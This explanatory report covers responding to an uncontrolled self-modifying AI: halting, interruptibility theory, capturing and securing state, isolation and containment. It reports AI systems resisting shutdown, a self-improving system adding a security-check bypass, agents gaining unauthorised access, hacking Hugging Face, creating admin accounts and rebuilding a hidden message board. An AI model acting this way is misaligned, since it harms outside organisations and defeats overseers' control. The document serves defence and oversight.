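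In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested a form of chip-level control in which advanced chips would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic and give the method their lowest rating, which means that it lacks even working prototypes.

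Hardware controls work best before a system has spread. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres. Once copies are running on personal computers, finding them all could be effectively impossible. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would themselves do enormous harm, which is a strong reason to halt the system early.

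Even inside a data centre, cutting the power erases whatever is in the machines' working memory, including the contexts and unfinished actions of the 200 workers. If the situation allows, it is better to suspend the processes and keep the power on until someone has copied their state.

### Designing systems to accept interruption

A system is easier to halt if it has no reason to resist. Researchers have reported that some language models obstructed attempts to shut them down in experiments. Theorists had already asked how to design an agent that would not obstruct shutdown.

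*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

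Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action as follows:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, Q(s′, a′) the estimated value of taking action a′ in it, and γ a discount on future rewards. Suppose going outside brings a robot no immediate reward and γ is 0.9. Once outside, fetching boxes is worth 10, but half the time a person interrupts the robot and carries it indoors, which is worth only 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows, which averages 6, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average. If sorting boxes indoors is worth 7, the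 Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The off-switch game, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), gives an agent a positive reason to allow a halt. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, then

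E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome.

The robot's willingness to wait depends on its uncertainty and on the person's judgement. When the stakes are equal, as in this example, waiting is better only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is harmful. Here, the robot will wait if the person's error rate is below 40%. If it becomes 99% sure that its action is good, it will wait only if that rate is below 1%. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never makes a mistake.

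An agent that accepts a halt may still build a successor that does not. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires an agent to shut down when told to, to neither prevent nor cause the command, and to build only successors that also obey it. The paper examines an approach that adjusts the agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to preserve the button. It will prefer to leave the shutdown code out of a successor if that saves even a little computing time. None of the proposals in the paper met all the requirements.

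Self-modification can undermine the assumptions behind each of these results. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee applies to a particular learning rule, which self-modification might replace. The off-switch game requires the robot to remain uncertain, but an update could make it more confident without making it more accurate. A successor can also inherit a fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which misleading test tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to bypass a web security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further development on clean ones. A fault in shutdown behaviour could spread in the same way. The developer should therefore keep the halt controls where the system cannot edit them, however cooperative it seems.

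### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI made the largest of the summer's pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

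OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It said it slowed down mainly because of the attack and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had not taken part in the attack.

Anthropic paused some testing and training after three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but did not give exact dates. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, although some environments were still awaiting a manual review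 or a better classifier.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It had teams of agents search its research environments for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

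Unauthorised access to other computers and concern about cyber capabilities prompted these pauses, not runaway self-improvement. OpenAI came closest to citing self-improvement when it said that rapid progress in its internal research had made better safeguards more urgent. The companies also had days or weeks to decide which work to stop and when to restart it. They would not have that long with a system that updated itself every five minutes.

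OpenAI has since made slowing down part of its normal practice. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company was pausing internal training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

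## Capturing the system's state

Investigators can examine only what responders managed to copy. For a self-modifying system, responders need to copy the model, everything else that influenced its behaviour, and the procedure that was about to change it. Some of this is safe on disk, but some exists only in working memory and can disappear within seconds.

### What a snapshot must contain

| Part of the state | What nobody can answer if it is lost |
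|---|---|
| Weights | What could the model do at the time? |
| Optimiser state: running averages that training keeps for each weight | How was the next update about to move the weights? |
| Random seeds | Which chance choices led to this particular output or update? |
| Data order | What did the model learn from just before it changed? |
| Memory store | Did a saved note, rather than the weights, cause the behaviour? |
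| Prompts and context | What was the model responding to when it acted? |
| Tool code | What did a tool really do when the model used it? |
| Update procedure | Which changes would the system have accepted next? |
| Running processes | What was still under way, and what had started it? |
| Pending actions | Which actions had taken effect, and which were about to? |
| Logs | When did the change begin, and in what order did events follow? |

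Routine checkpoints leave out much of this because they are meant to let interrupted work continue. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a training checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the training data and settings such as the schedule for the size of updates. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. One common type saves the conversation, memory and pending steps, but not the agent's working files or running programs. A developer with a training checkpoint and this type of agent checkpoint would still lack the running programs and probably the update procedure.

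Even a single agent on one computer leaves evidence in many places. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see what had changed, a method that misses anything not written to disk. Session transcripts held the conversations and tool calls, but scheduled tasks, delegated tasks and credentials each had their own files. Runtime logs went to the operating system's temporary directory, which a restart may empty.

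Much of the most telling evidence is never saved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the model's internal activity, its assembled context and network traffic in transit among the items that systems rarely save. Instructions that misled an agent may disappear when the task ends, because manipulated context may exist only briefly (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). The agent's own memory store is no substitute, because the agent writes notes to help with later tasks, not to record who did what. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that existing memory systems for agents may not support an investigation.

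Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Weights would normally come late in that order, because they stay the same once a model is in use. In the example system, the training job overwrites them at every update, so they belong near the start.

### Whether to halt or capture first

Ending the system's processes before capturing its state erases working memory, but capturing the state while they run gives the system time to send data out, start new jobs or alter the files that responders are copying. Responders can deal with this conflict in three ways.

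A full stop, which ends every process or cuts the power, is a last resort because it leaves investigators with only the files, logs and last checkpoint.

Briefly suspending the processes keeps their memory in place for copying, but this works only on machines the developer controls. An outside service will keep processing any request it has already received, and it may close the connection while a process is suspended. The copy would then show the process waiting for a reply that had already been sent and lost.

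Continuous recording preserves the system's state from before the alarm, which neither of the other methods can recover, but it uses a great deal of storage and can slow the system down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that saving a model with 70 billion parameters holds up training for 30 to 60 seconds if training waits for the save to finish, but for less than a second if the copying runs in the background. Even with background copying, the next update must not overwrite weights that the software has yet to copy. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a checkpointing system for large models, therefore counts any wait before the next update as part of the delay a checkpoint causes.

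Designers could also make a system easier to capture. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a way to shut down and rebuild an agent's working environment between actions. Each action must run as a fresh process and leave nothing behind except files in agreed places. If an agent breaks these rules, for instance by starting a background server it needs later, the controller keeps the environment running. The aim is to free up memory, but the same rules would also mean that much less information is lost when investigators shut a system down. They are of limited help in an emergency, because responders may not be able to wait for an action to finish and an uncontrolled system may already have broken the rules.

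The methods work best in combination. The developer could record the workers' contexts, tool calls and pending actions as they occur, save the weights at every update, and suspend the whole system when an alarm sounds. If suspension failed, the developer could still stop the system completely. The contexts are small enough to record continuously. If each of the 200 workers' contexts holds a million tokens (word fragments) at four bytes per token, together they take up about 0.8 GB.

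### A consistent snapshot of several workers

A snapshot can mislead if its parts were captured at different times, even if each part is accurate. If responders copied a worker's files and then its memory a few seconds later, the memory might refer to text that the copied files do not contain. *DeltaBox* (2026), a tool for saving and restoring agents' working environments, captures files and process memory together to avoid this problem.

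The same problem arises between workers that exchange messages. Suppose workers A, B and C share a budget of 100 hours of computing time and can transfer hours to one another. A starts with 50, B with 30 and C with 20. Responders copy A, which then sends 10 hours to B, and they copy B after the hours arrive. The copies show 50 + 40 + 20 = 110 hours. If responders instead copy B before the transfer arrives and A after sending it, the copies show only 90. An investigator might conclude that the system had created or hidden resources.

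Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this problem in 1985 for processes that have no common clock and so cannot all record their state at the same instant. Their algorithm uses a special message called a marker:

1. Any worker can start the snapshot. It records its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. A worker that receives its first marker records its own state and records the channel that delivered the marker as empty. It then sends markers along its own outgoing channels before any other message.
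3. After recording its state, a worker also records every message that arrives on each remaining incoming channel until a marker arrives there. Those messages were in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every worker has received a marker on every incoming channel.

In the table below, A can send only to B, B only to C, and C only to A.

| Event | A | B | C | In transit | Added to the snapshot |
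|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C sends 5 hours to A | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | |
| A starts the snapshot and sends a marker to B | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | A has 50 |
| A sends 10 hours to B | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | |
| The 5 hours reach A | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 in transit from C to A |
| B sends 8 hours to C | 45 | 22 | 15 | 18 | |
| A's marker reaches B, and B sends one to C | 45 | 22 | 15 | 18 | B has 22; nothing in transit from A to B |
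| The 8 hours reach C | 45 | 22 | 23 | 10 | |
| B's marker reaches C, and C sends one to A | 45 | 22 | 23 | 10 | C has 23; nothing in transit from B to C |
| C's marker reaches A | 45 | 22 | 23 | 10 | Snapshot complete |

The snapshot adds up to the correct total, 50 + 22 + 23 + 5 = 100. Yet the system was never in this state, because A had already sent 10 hours by the time B's balance fell to 22. It could have been in this state if B had sent its 8 hours slightly earlier. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could always have gone from the state in which the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to the state in which the snapshot ended.

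Investigators can therefore rely on such a snapshot for facts that, once true, stay true. If it shows that a worker had sent a password to an outside machine, the worker had done so by the time the snapshot ended. If it shows no such message, the worker had not sent the password when the snapshot began, but may have sent it since. The snapshot does not reliably show whether two things were true at the same moment, such as whether A had 50 hours while B had 22.

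Chandy and Lamport assume that channels deliver every message in order, that a chain of channels connects the worker that starts the snapshot to every other worker, and that all workers follow the rules. The last two assumptions are doubtful in an emergency. A worker that had edited its own code might ignore markers, and a job running on an outside service might have no known channel to the rest. The software that handles markers should therefore run on the host machines, at a level the workers cannot modify.

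The original algorithm leaves the system running, but a small change would make it halt the system too. The host software could suspend each worker as soon as it had recorded the worker's state and sent its markers, and hold later messages unread. In the example, A would never send its 10 hours, and the three workers would stop in exactly the state the snapshot records.

### How large the snapshot would be

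The example system's one trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Adam, the most common training method for large models, stores another 12 bytes per parameter, according to *FastPersist*: four for a more precise copy of the weight and four for each of two running averages. The full training state therefore takes up 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB.

| What responders save | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 50 GB per second |
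|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 2 TB | 40 seconds |
| Weights and Adam training state | 14 | 14 TB | 280 seconds |

These figures assume decimal units, no compression and a steady 50 GB per second across the whole cluster. Real checkpoints are close to the estimated sizes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is also 14 bytes per parameter. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports a 13.8 TB checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model running on 3,072 graphics processors (GPUs). That cluster saved at 273 GB per second, so a complete save would have taken about 51 seconds.

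Some newer training systems compute with weights at even lower precision. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes one that converts such weights to a 16-bit format when it saves them. Investigators would then also need the conversion settings, because without them the saved model might behave slightly differently from the running one.

The calculation also leaves out the workers' memory. If each uses 50 GB, the 200 workers add another 10 TB and 200 seconds, which brings the total to eight minutes. A system that updates itself every five minutes would change during that time, so responders must suspend it before copying it.

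Saving the full training state every five minutes would produce about 4,000 TB a day, and saving only the weights would produce 576 TB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a method that saves only the parameters that have changed, which takes 5 to 20 GB per save for a 70-billion-parameter model. That helps if an update changes only a small part of the model, but ordinary training changes nearly all of it. A developer would probably have to keep every version for a few hours and then delete some of them, with all deletions suspended if an alarm is raised.

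### Two forensic experiments

In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) studied models that keep learning after release, such as one in a self-driving car. The manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches the model in the car, so investigators have to recover the current version from the car's memory. This is hard because a GPU holds the weights as long runs of unlabelled numbers. Their tool searches an image of main memory for the object that represents the model. It uses the names, shapes and addresses stored with that object to find each layer's weights in a second image, taken from the GPU. The tool then rebuilds the model in a new program.

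The researchers tested the tool on 30 models, covering five types of model in three versions each of two programming frameworks. The tool recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

In another test, two models kept training while the researchers took ten memory images, five minutes apart. Partway through, the researchers added poisoned data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a wrong answer. The rebuilt models matched the running ones in accuracy and in how often the backdoor worked. Having the weights also made backdoors easier to detect. In a related experiment, a method that inspected the weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model, with four false alarms, while a method that could only query the models from outside found none.

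The test on models in training is the closest to a self-modifying system, but the researchers copied the GPU's memory just after main memory, so the copy could have combined layers from two successive updates. The model would perform almost identically after either update, so the copy's accuracy could match the original's even if the layers were mixed.

*Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, by Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, describes a tool for capturing the state of running processes. The tool takes frequent snapshots of containers, which package a program with its files and keep it separate from others on the same machine. The first snapshot is complete, and later ones save only the memory that has changed.

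In one experiment, the researchers planted code that ran briefly in memory, read private data from a web server and sent it out without writing to the disk. The tool took 19 snapshots in 43 seconds. The researchers used these snapshots to recover the code, the stolen data and the address that received it, none of which they could find in the server's logs or files.

Saving only the changes reduced each snapshot of the web server from 217 MB to 15 MB, or 18 GB an hour at one snapshot every three seconds. The interruption fell only from 1.27 seconds to 1.19, so the server would be suspended about 40% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the overhead as low. Snapshots can also miss short events. A one-second process has a two-in-three chance of falling between snapshots at this interval, and an attacker who knew the schedule could always avoid them. Stoyanov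 and colleagues suggest random intervals as a partial remedy.

Both experiments were tiny compared with a frontier training cluster. The largest model that Oygenblik and colleagues recovered had about 95 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the example system's. It ran on one consumer GPU in a computer with 16 GB of memory. Stoyanov and colleagues used two computers with 62 GB of memory each. They did not test machine-learning training, they warn that GPUs can cause snapshots to fail, and their tool cannot yet link events across machines. Neither experiment had to capture thousands of processors while they exchanged messages, as would be necessary on a real cluster.

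A developer would normally save the weights with its own checkpointing software, but an uncontrolled system might have altered that software. Reading the weights directly from memory would provide an independent check.

### Keeping the evidence trustworthy

Responders should compute a hash of each item as soon as they have copied it, so that any later change can be detected. Stoyanov and colleagues also include each snapshot's hash in the next one, so altering the fifth of 19 snapshots would invalidate its hash and every later one. But anyone able to rewrite the whole series could also recompute the hashes, so responders need to store the latest hash somewhere else, preferably with an outside party.

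A matching hash proves only that the copy has not changed since responders made it. If the system had interfered with the capture software, the snapshot could be false and its hash would still match. Stoyanov and colleagues assume that the host's operating system and the capture tools are sound, and they accept that an attacker who broke out of a container could undermine the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, so a developer cannot take that assumption for granted.

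Each item also needs a custody record listing who copied it, when, from which machine and with which tool, as well as every later transfer and every person who opened it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want such records to withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator. They regard custody as an open problem for AI components that keep changing, although ordinary forensic standards already cover it. For a self-modifying system, the record should at least identify the update that produced each copy, since two files with the same name may hold different versions of the model. It should also list whatever responders failed to capture, so that a review board does not mistake a gap in the evidence for proof that nothing happened.

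Logs need the strictest protection because they may be the only record of what happened between snapshots. A system that can edit its logs can erase the evidence of its changes, including the edit to the logs. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old logs to free up space or removing a logging step to make its tools run faster. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in a folder under the user's account, where an agent with unrestricted command-line access could change them.

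It is safer for the host software to send each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. The system should have no credentials for that machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs of each component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and identifiers, so that investigators can work out which component contributed to an incident. These logs will contain passwords and private data, so they need protection from outsiders too.

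The host software should write a log entry before each action runs and a second when the result comes back. If the system halts in between, the unmatched entry marks an action that may have taken effect. If that action was a request to an outside service, responders can then check whether the service carried it out.

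## Isolating the system and its copies

Responders must cut the halted system off from everything it could reach, in case the halt missed something, such as a delegated job that is still running. They must also secure the snapshot, which is itself a copy of the suspect system that anyone with suitable hardware could run. The snapshot needs protection mainly from people, because a stored copy does nothing until someone loads it.

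### Cutting off the halted system

Responders should normally block the network first, because one block can stop traffic from processes they don't yet know about. The block has to cover internal services as well as the internet, and incoming messages as well as outgoing ones, since a message from outside could start a new task. On 20 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access for work in the affected research environment, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

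Credentials remain dangerous after the halt because a surviving delegated job or another AI system can still use them. Responders therefore have to revoke every credential that the system held, could have read or had created, and replace any key used to issue new ones. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew to be affected and then began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

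A problem can spread from one system to another through shared storage. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Halting the first model would not have prevented this. In the example system, responders would copy the memory store for the snapshot, block access to the original and give any other agents that rely on it a clean replacement.

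People with access can undo the isolation, for instance by moving a file to another machine where it is easier to examine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. Few people should be able to reach the halted system, and restoring a connection should require more than one person.

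### Securing the snapshot and other copies of the weights

Responders should encrypt the snapshot, store it on machines with no network connection and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief would need to steal both the snapshot and the key. The workers' contexts may contain passwords, which is another reason to revoke credentials early.

Other copies of the weights may exist outside the snapshot. The example system's developer might hold saved versions, backups, compressed versions that need less computing power to run, and test copies that staff made for themselves. Searching for a matching hash finds only exact copies, so responders also need records of which model each file came from.

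Finding every copy can take longer than expected. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack and locked down the weights. On 25 July they stopped training and running the main model's derivatives. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, one that received little traffic. Searching for activity will tend to miss such copies, so responders should search storage too. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations.

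### Tracing what has already left

Isolating the system does not contain what it has already passed on. Its code may be running in other programs, its outputs may be in training data, and other agents may have read its notes. A successor system may have learned from any of these.

Suppose the example system's alarm sounds on day 30, and the last check that found nothing wrong was on day 20. Investigators list everything the system has produced since day 20 and find out where each item went. They then trace each recipient's outputs in the same way, and continue until they find no new recipients.

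| Round | What investigators follow | What they add to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's outputs since day 20 | 60 code changes in other programs, 2 datasets, 1 shared memory store |
| 2 | Everything that used those items | 5 services, 3 models, 40 agents |
| 3 | The outputs of those services, models and agents | 1 dataset and 1 model trained on it |
| 4 | That model's outputs | Nothing |

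The list now has 113 items, and isolating them all could halt much of the company's work. Selective quarantine, which Gong and colleagues recommend, would be more practical. The developer could isolate the four models immediately, because a fault in their weights would be hard to see. People could then review the 60 code changes while the services ran on older code.

The list can be incomplete because it starts on day 20, and the fault may have begun earlier without anyone noticing. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened. Logs also have gaps. If each transfer has a 95% chance of appearing in the logs, investigators can follow a chain of five transfers 77% of the time and a chain of ten 60% of the time.

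Influence can also persist after the original material has gone, because a model may have learned from it in ways that a list of files would not show. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a shared service that agents had compromised, which incidentally erased a message board they had set up there. Agents rebuilt the board on 8 July, running on a model that had trained while the original board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

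Affected outside organisations are even harder to trace. In its first public statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, it added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Two teams searching separately can estimate how many affected items remain unfound. If one team finds 80 items, the other finds 75 and 60 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 80 × 75 / 60 = 100. Together the teams have found 95, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same logs and so miss the same items. To reduce this risk, one team could start from the system's records and the other from the programs and datasets that might have received its work.

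### When to relax isolation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for deciding how to contain an AI system and when to stop. It covers only cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response will work, so Gruetzemacher recommends preparing to prevent such cases. If it is possible but extremely costly, the response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

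In an accidental case, control fails because of how systems interact or how heavily people depend on them. For example, many agents may react to one another faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers here, automatic measures that developers set up beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall sharply. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally works against human control and may adapt to the response. For this case he recommends graduated escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they verify that it is safe to lift.

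| Severity | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| Class 2: shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production |

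Responders should use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for it. A developer that isolates one system in its own data centre is using a Class 0 measure.

Containment stops the harm temporarily, and the second stage, threat neutralisation, removes its cause. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before this stage is complete "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. After an accidental failure, removing the cause may be as simple as disabling the mechanism agents used to coordinate. But an adversarial system might have left dormant copies elsewhere or deceive the people trying to remove it. If it returned, it could also have learned from its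 first failure, which would leave responders worse off than before.

OpenAI's experience in July supports the argument. Before resuming cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the company revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found in the compromised service. By the next day, agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board. However, the leaders handling the response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered, and a rule against relaxing isolation too early would have helped only if they had known what to remove.

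Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to verify an incident, so it includes no detailed test for when a threat has gone. The surest method he describes is to leave containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. His rule also needs adapting when the developer deliberately preserves the suspect system. The developer could restore its other networks once it had removed stray copies, credentials and affected successors, but the snapshot would have to stay isolated for as long as it existed.

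### Apollo Research's playbook

Where Gruetzemacher chooses a response by cause and severity, Stix and colleagues classify incidents by their outcome. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then defined three categories:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm and is difficult but possible to contain. It starts at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.
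- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The categories depend on severity and persistence. Persistence covers both how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and how hard it is to interrupt harm already in progress. This distinction is useful for a self-modifying system, because halting it addresses the first difficulty and tracing its outputs helps with the second. But Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an incident that is minor but hard to stop, as a small fault that spreads through successors could be. They list such incidents as a subject for further research.

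For prevention, they recommend limiting where developers use an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. They call for emergency response plans but do not provide one. Their advice can still guide isolation, because responders can remove resources such as network connections and revoke the permissions that credentials carry.

In their playbook, Stix and colleagues are less optimistic than Gruetzemacher about removing a threat completely. They argue that even a system with the right goals could malfunction, and that nobody can rule this out in advance, so they want developers to reassess the risk whenever a system's circumstances change. On that view, restoring access creates a new risk even after a successful clean-up. A developer could follow both approaches by removing every cause it can find, then restoring access to unaffected systems one connection at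 a time and keeping each step easy to reverse.

### Whether responders can identify the type of incident early

Gruetzemacher's framework would be easier to use if responders knew from the start whether they faced an accident or an adversary. He acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell them apart when an incident is first detected, and the Hugging Face attack shows how hard that can be.

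On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack began, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in a cybersecurity test. They decided they did not need to stop the test. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it described the work of an attacker and did not know which model was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise found that the agents were trying to solve their test.

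The agents' behaviour fits neither of Gruetzemacher's labels well. Nobody planned their coordination, as in an accidental case, but they also worked around controls, as an adversary would. Some recognised in their written reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised and took it anyway, while others refused to take part.

Evidence of intent may also arrive late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* places evidence of strategic concealment at Level 4 of its scale of warning signs, alongside widespread incidents and measurable harm. Responders who wait for such evidence before choosing strict isolation could end up isolating the system only after harm has occurred.

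It is therefore safer to isolate the system automatically, as in an accidental case, but to require human verification before reconnecting it, as in an adversarial one. This will prolong some harmless incidents, but the disruption is much smaller for one company's research system than for a national network.

### What isolation costs the investigation

The more strictly responders isolate a system, the less its surroundings resemble those in which it misbehaved. The example system's 200 workers might misbehave only when they exchange messages, edit tools and use outside services. An investigator who runs one worker in an isolated environment might see nothing unusual.

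Safeguards can hide a problem in the same way. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs in its original set-up and in 0.01% with such safeguards, investigators who run it 300 times would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour in the original set-up but only a 3% chance with the safeguards. They could instead build imitation services inside the isolated environment and leave the safeguards off, but that takes time and the imitation may omit whatever caused the behaviour.

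Isolation also limits the tools investigators can use. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A developer should have such a model ready before an emergency.

Outside experts face even tighter limits, because each additional person with access increases the risk that the snapshot will leak. A developer may also restrict what they see for other reasons. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report traces the agents' unauthorised communication back to May.

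### How many copies to keep

A single copy of the snapshot is easier to guard, but a damaged disk could end the investigation. Several copies protect against loss and let teams check one another's results, but each one could be stolen. Suppose that each storage site has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy and a separate 1% chance of leaking it, and that the sites fail independently. Going from one site to three cuts the chance of losing every copy in a given year from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance of at least one leak from 1% to about 3%.

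| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to lose | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | About 2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | About 3% |

A second copy greatly reduces the risk of loss, but a third adds as much risk of a leak as the second did and gives very little further protection. Two sealed copies at separate sites are therefore a reasonable default. Investigators could make a temporary working copy for each experiment and erase it afterwards.

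Keeping no copy removes the risk of a leak from storage but rules out further tests of the original. Any copies that responders have failed to find would remain, and they would be harder to recognise. If a suspicious model appeared a year later, the developer could compare its hash with the recorded one, but not its weights or behaviour with the original's. That is a strong reason to keep the snapshot at least until tracing is finished, and to leave any deletion to the review board.

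## Testing the frozen model

Once the snapshot is secure, investigators can load its weights onto isolated machines and run the model as often as they like. They can put it back in the situation it faced before the incident, change one detail and see whether it acts differently. They can also compare it with earlier versions and measure its internal activity as it runs.

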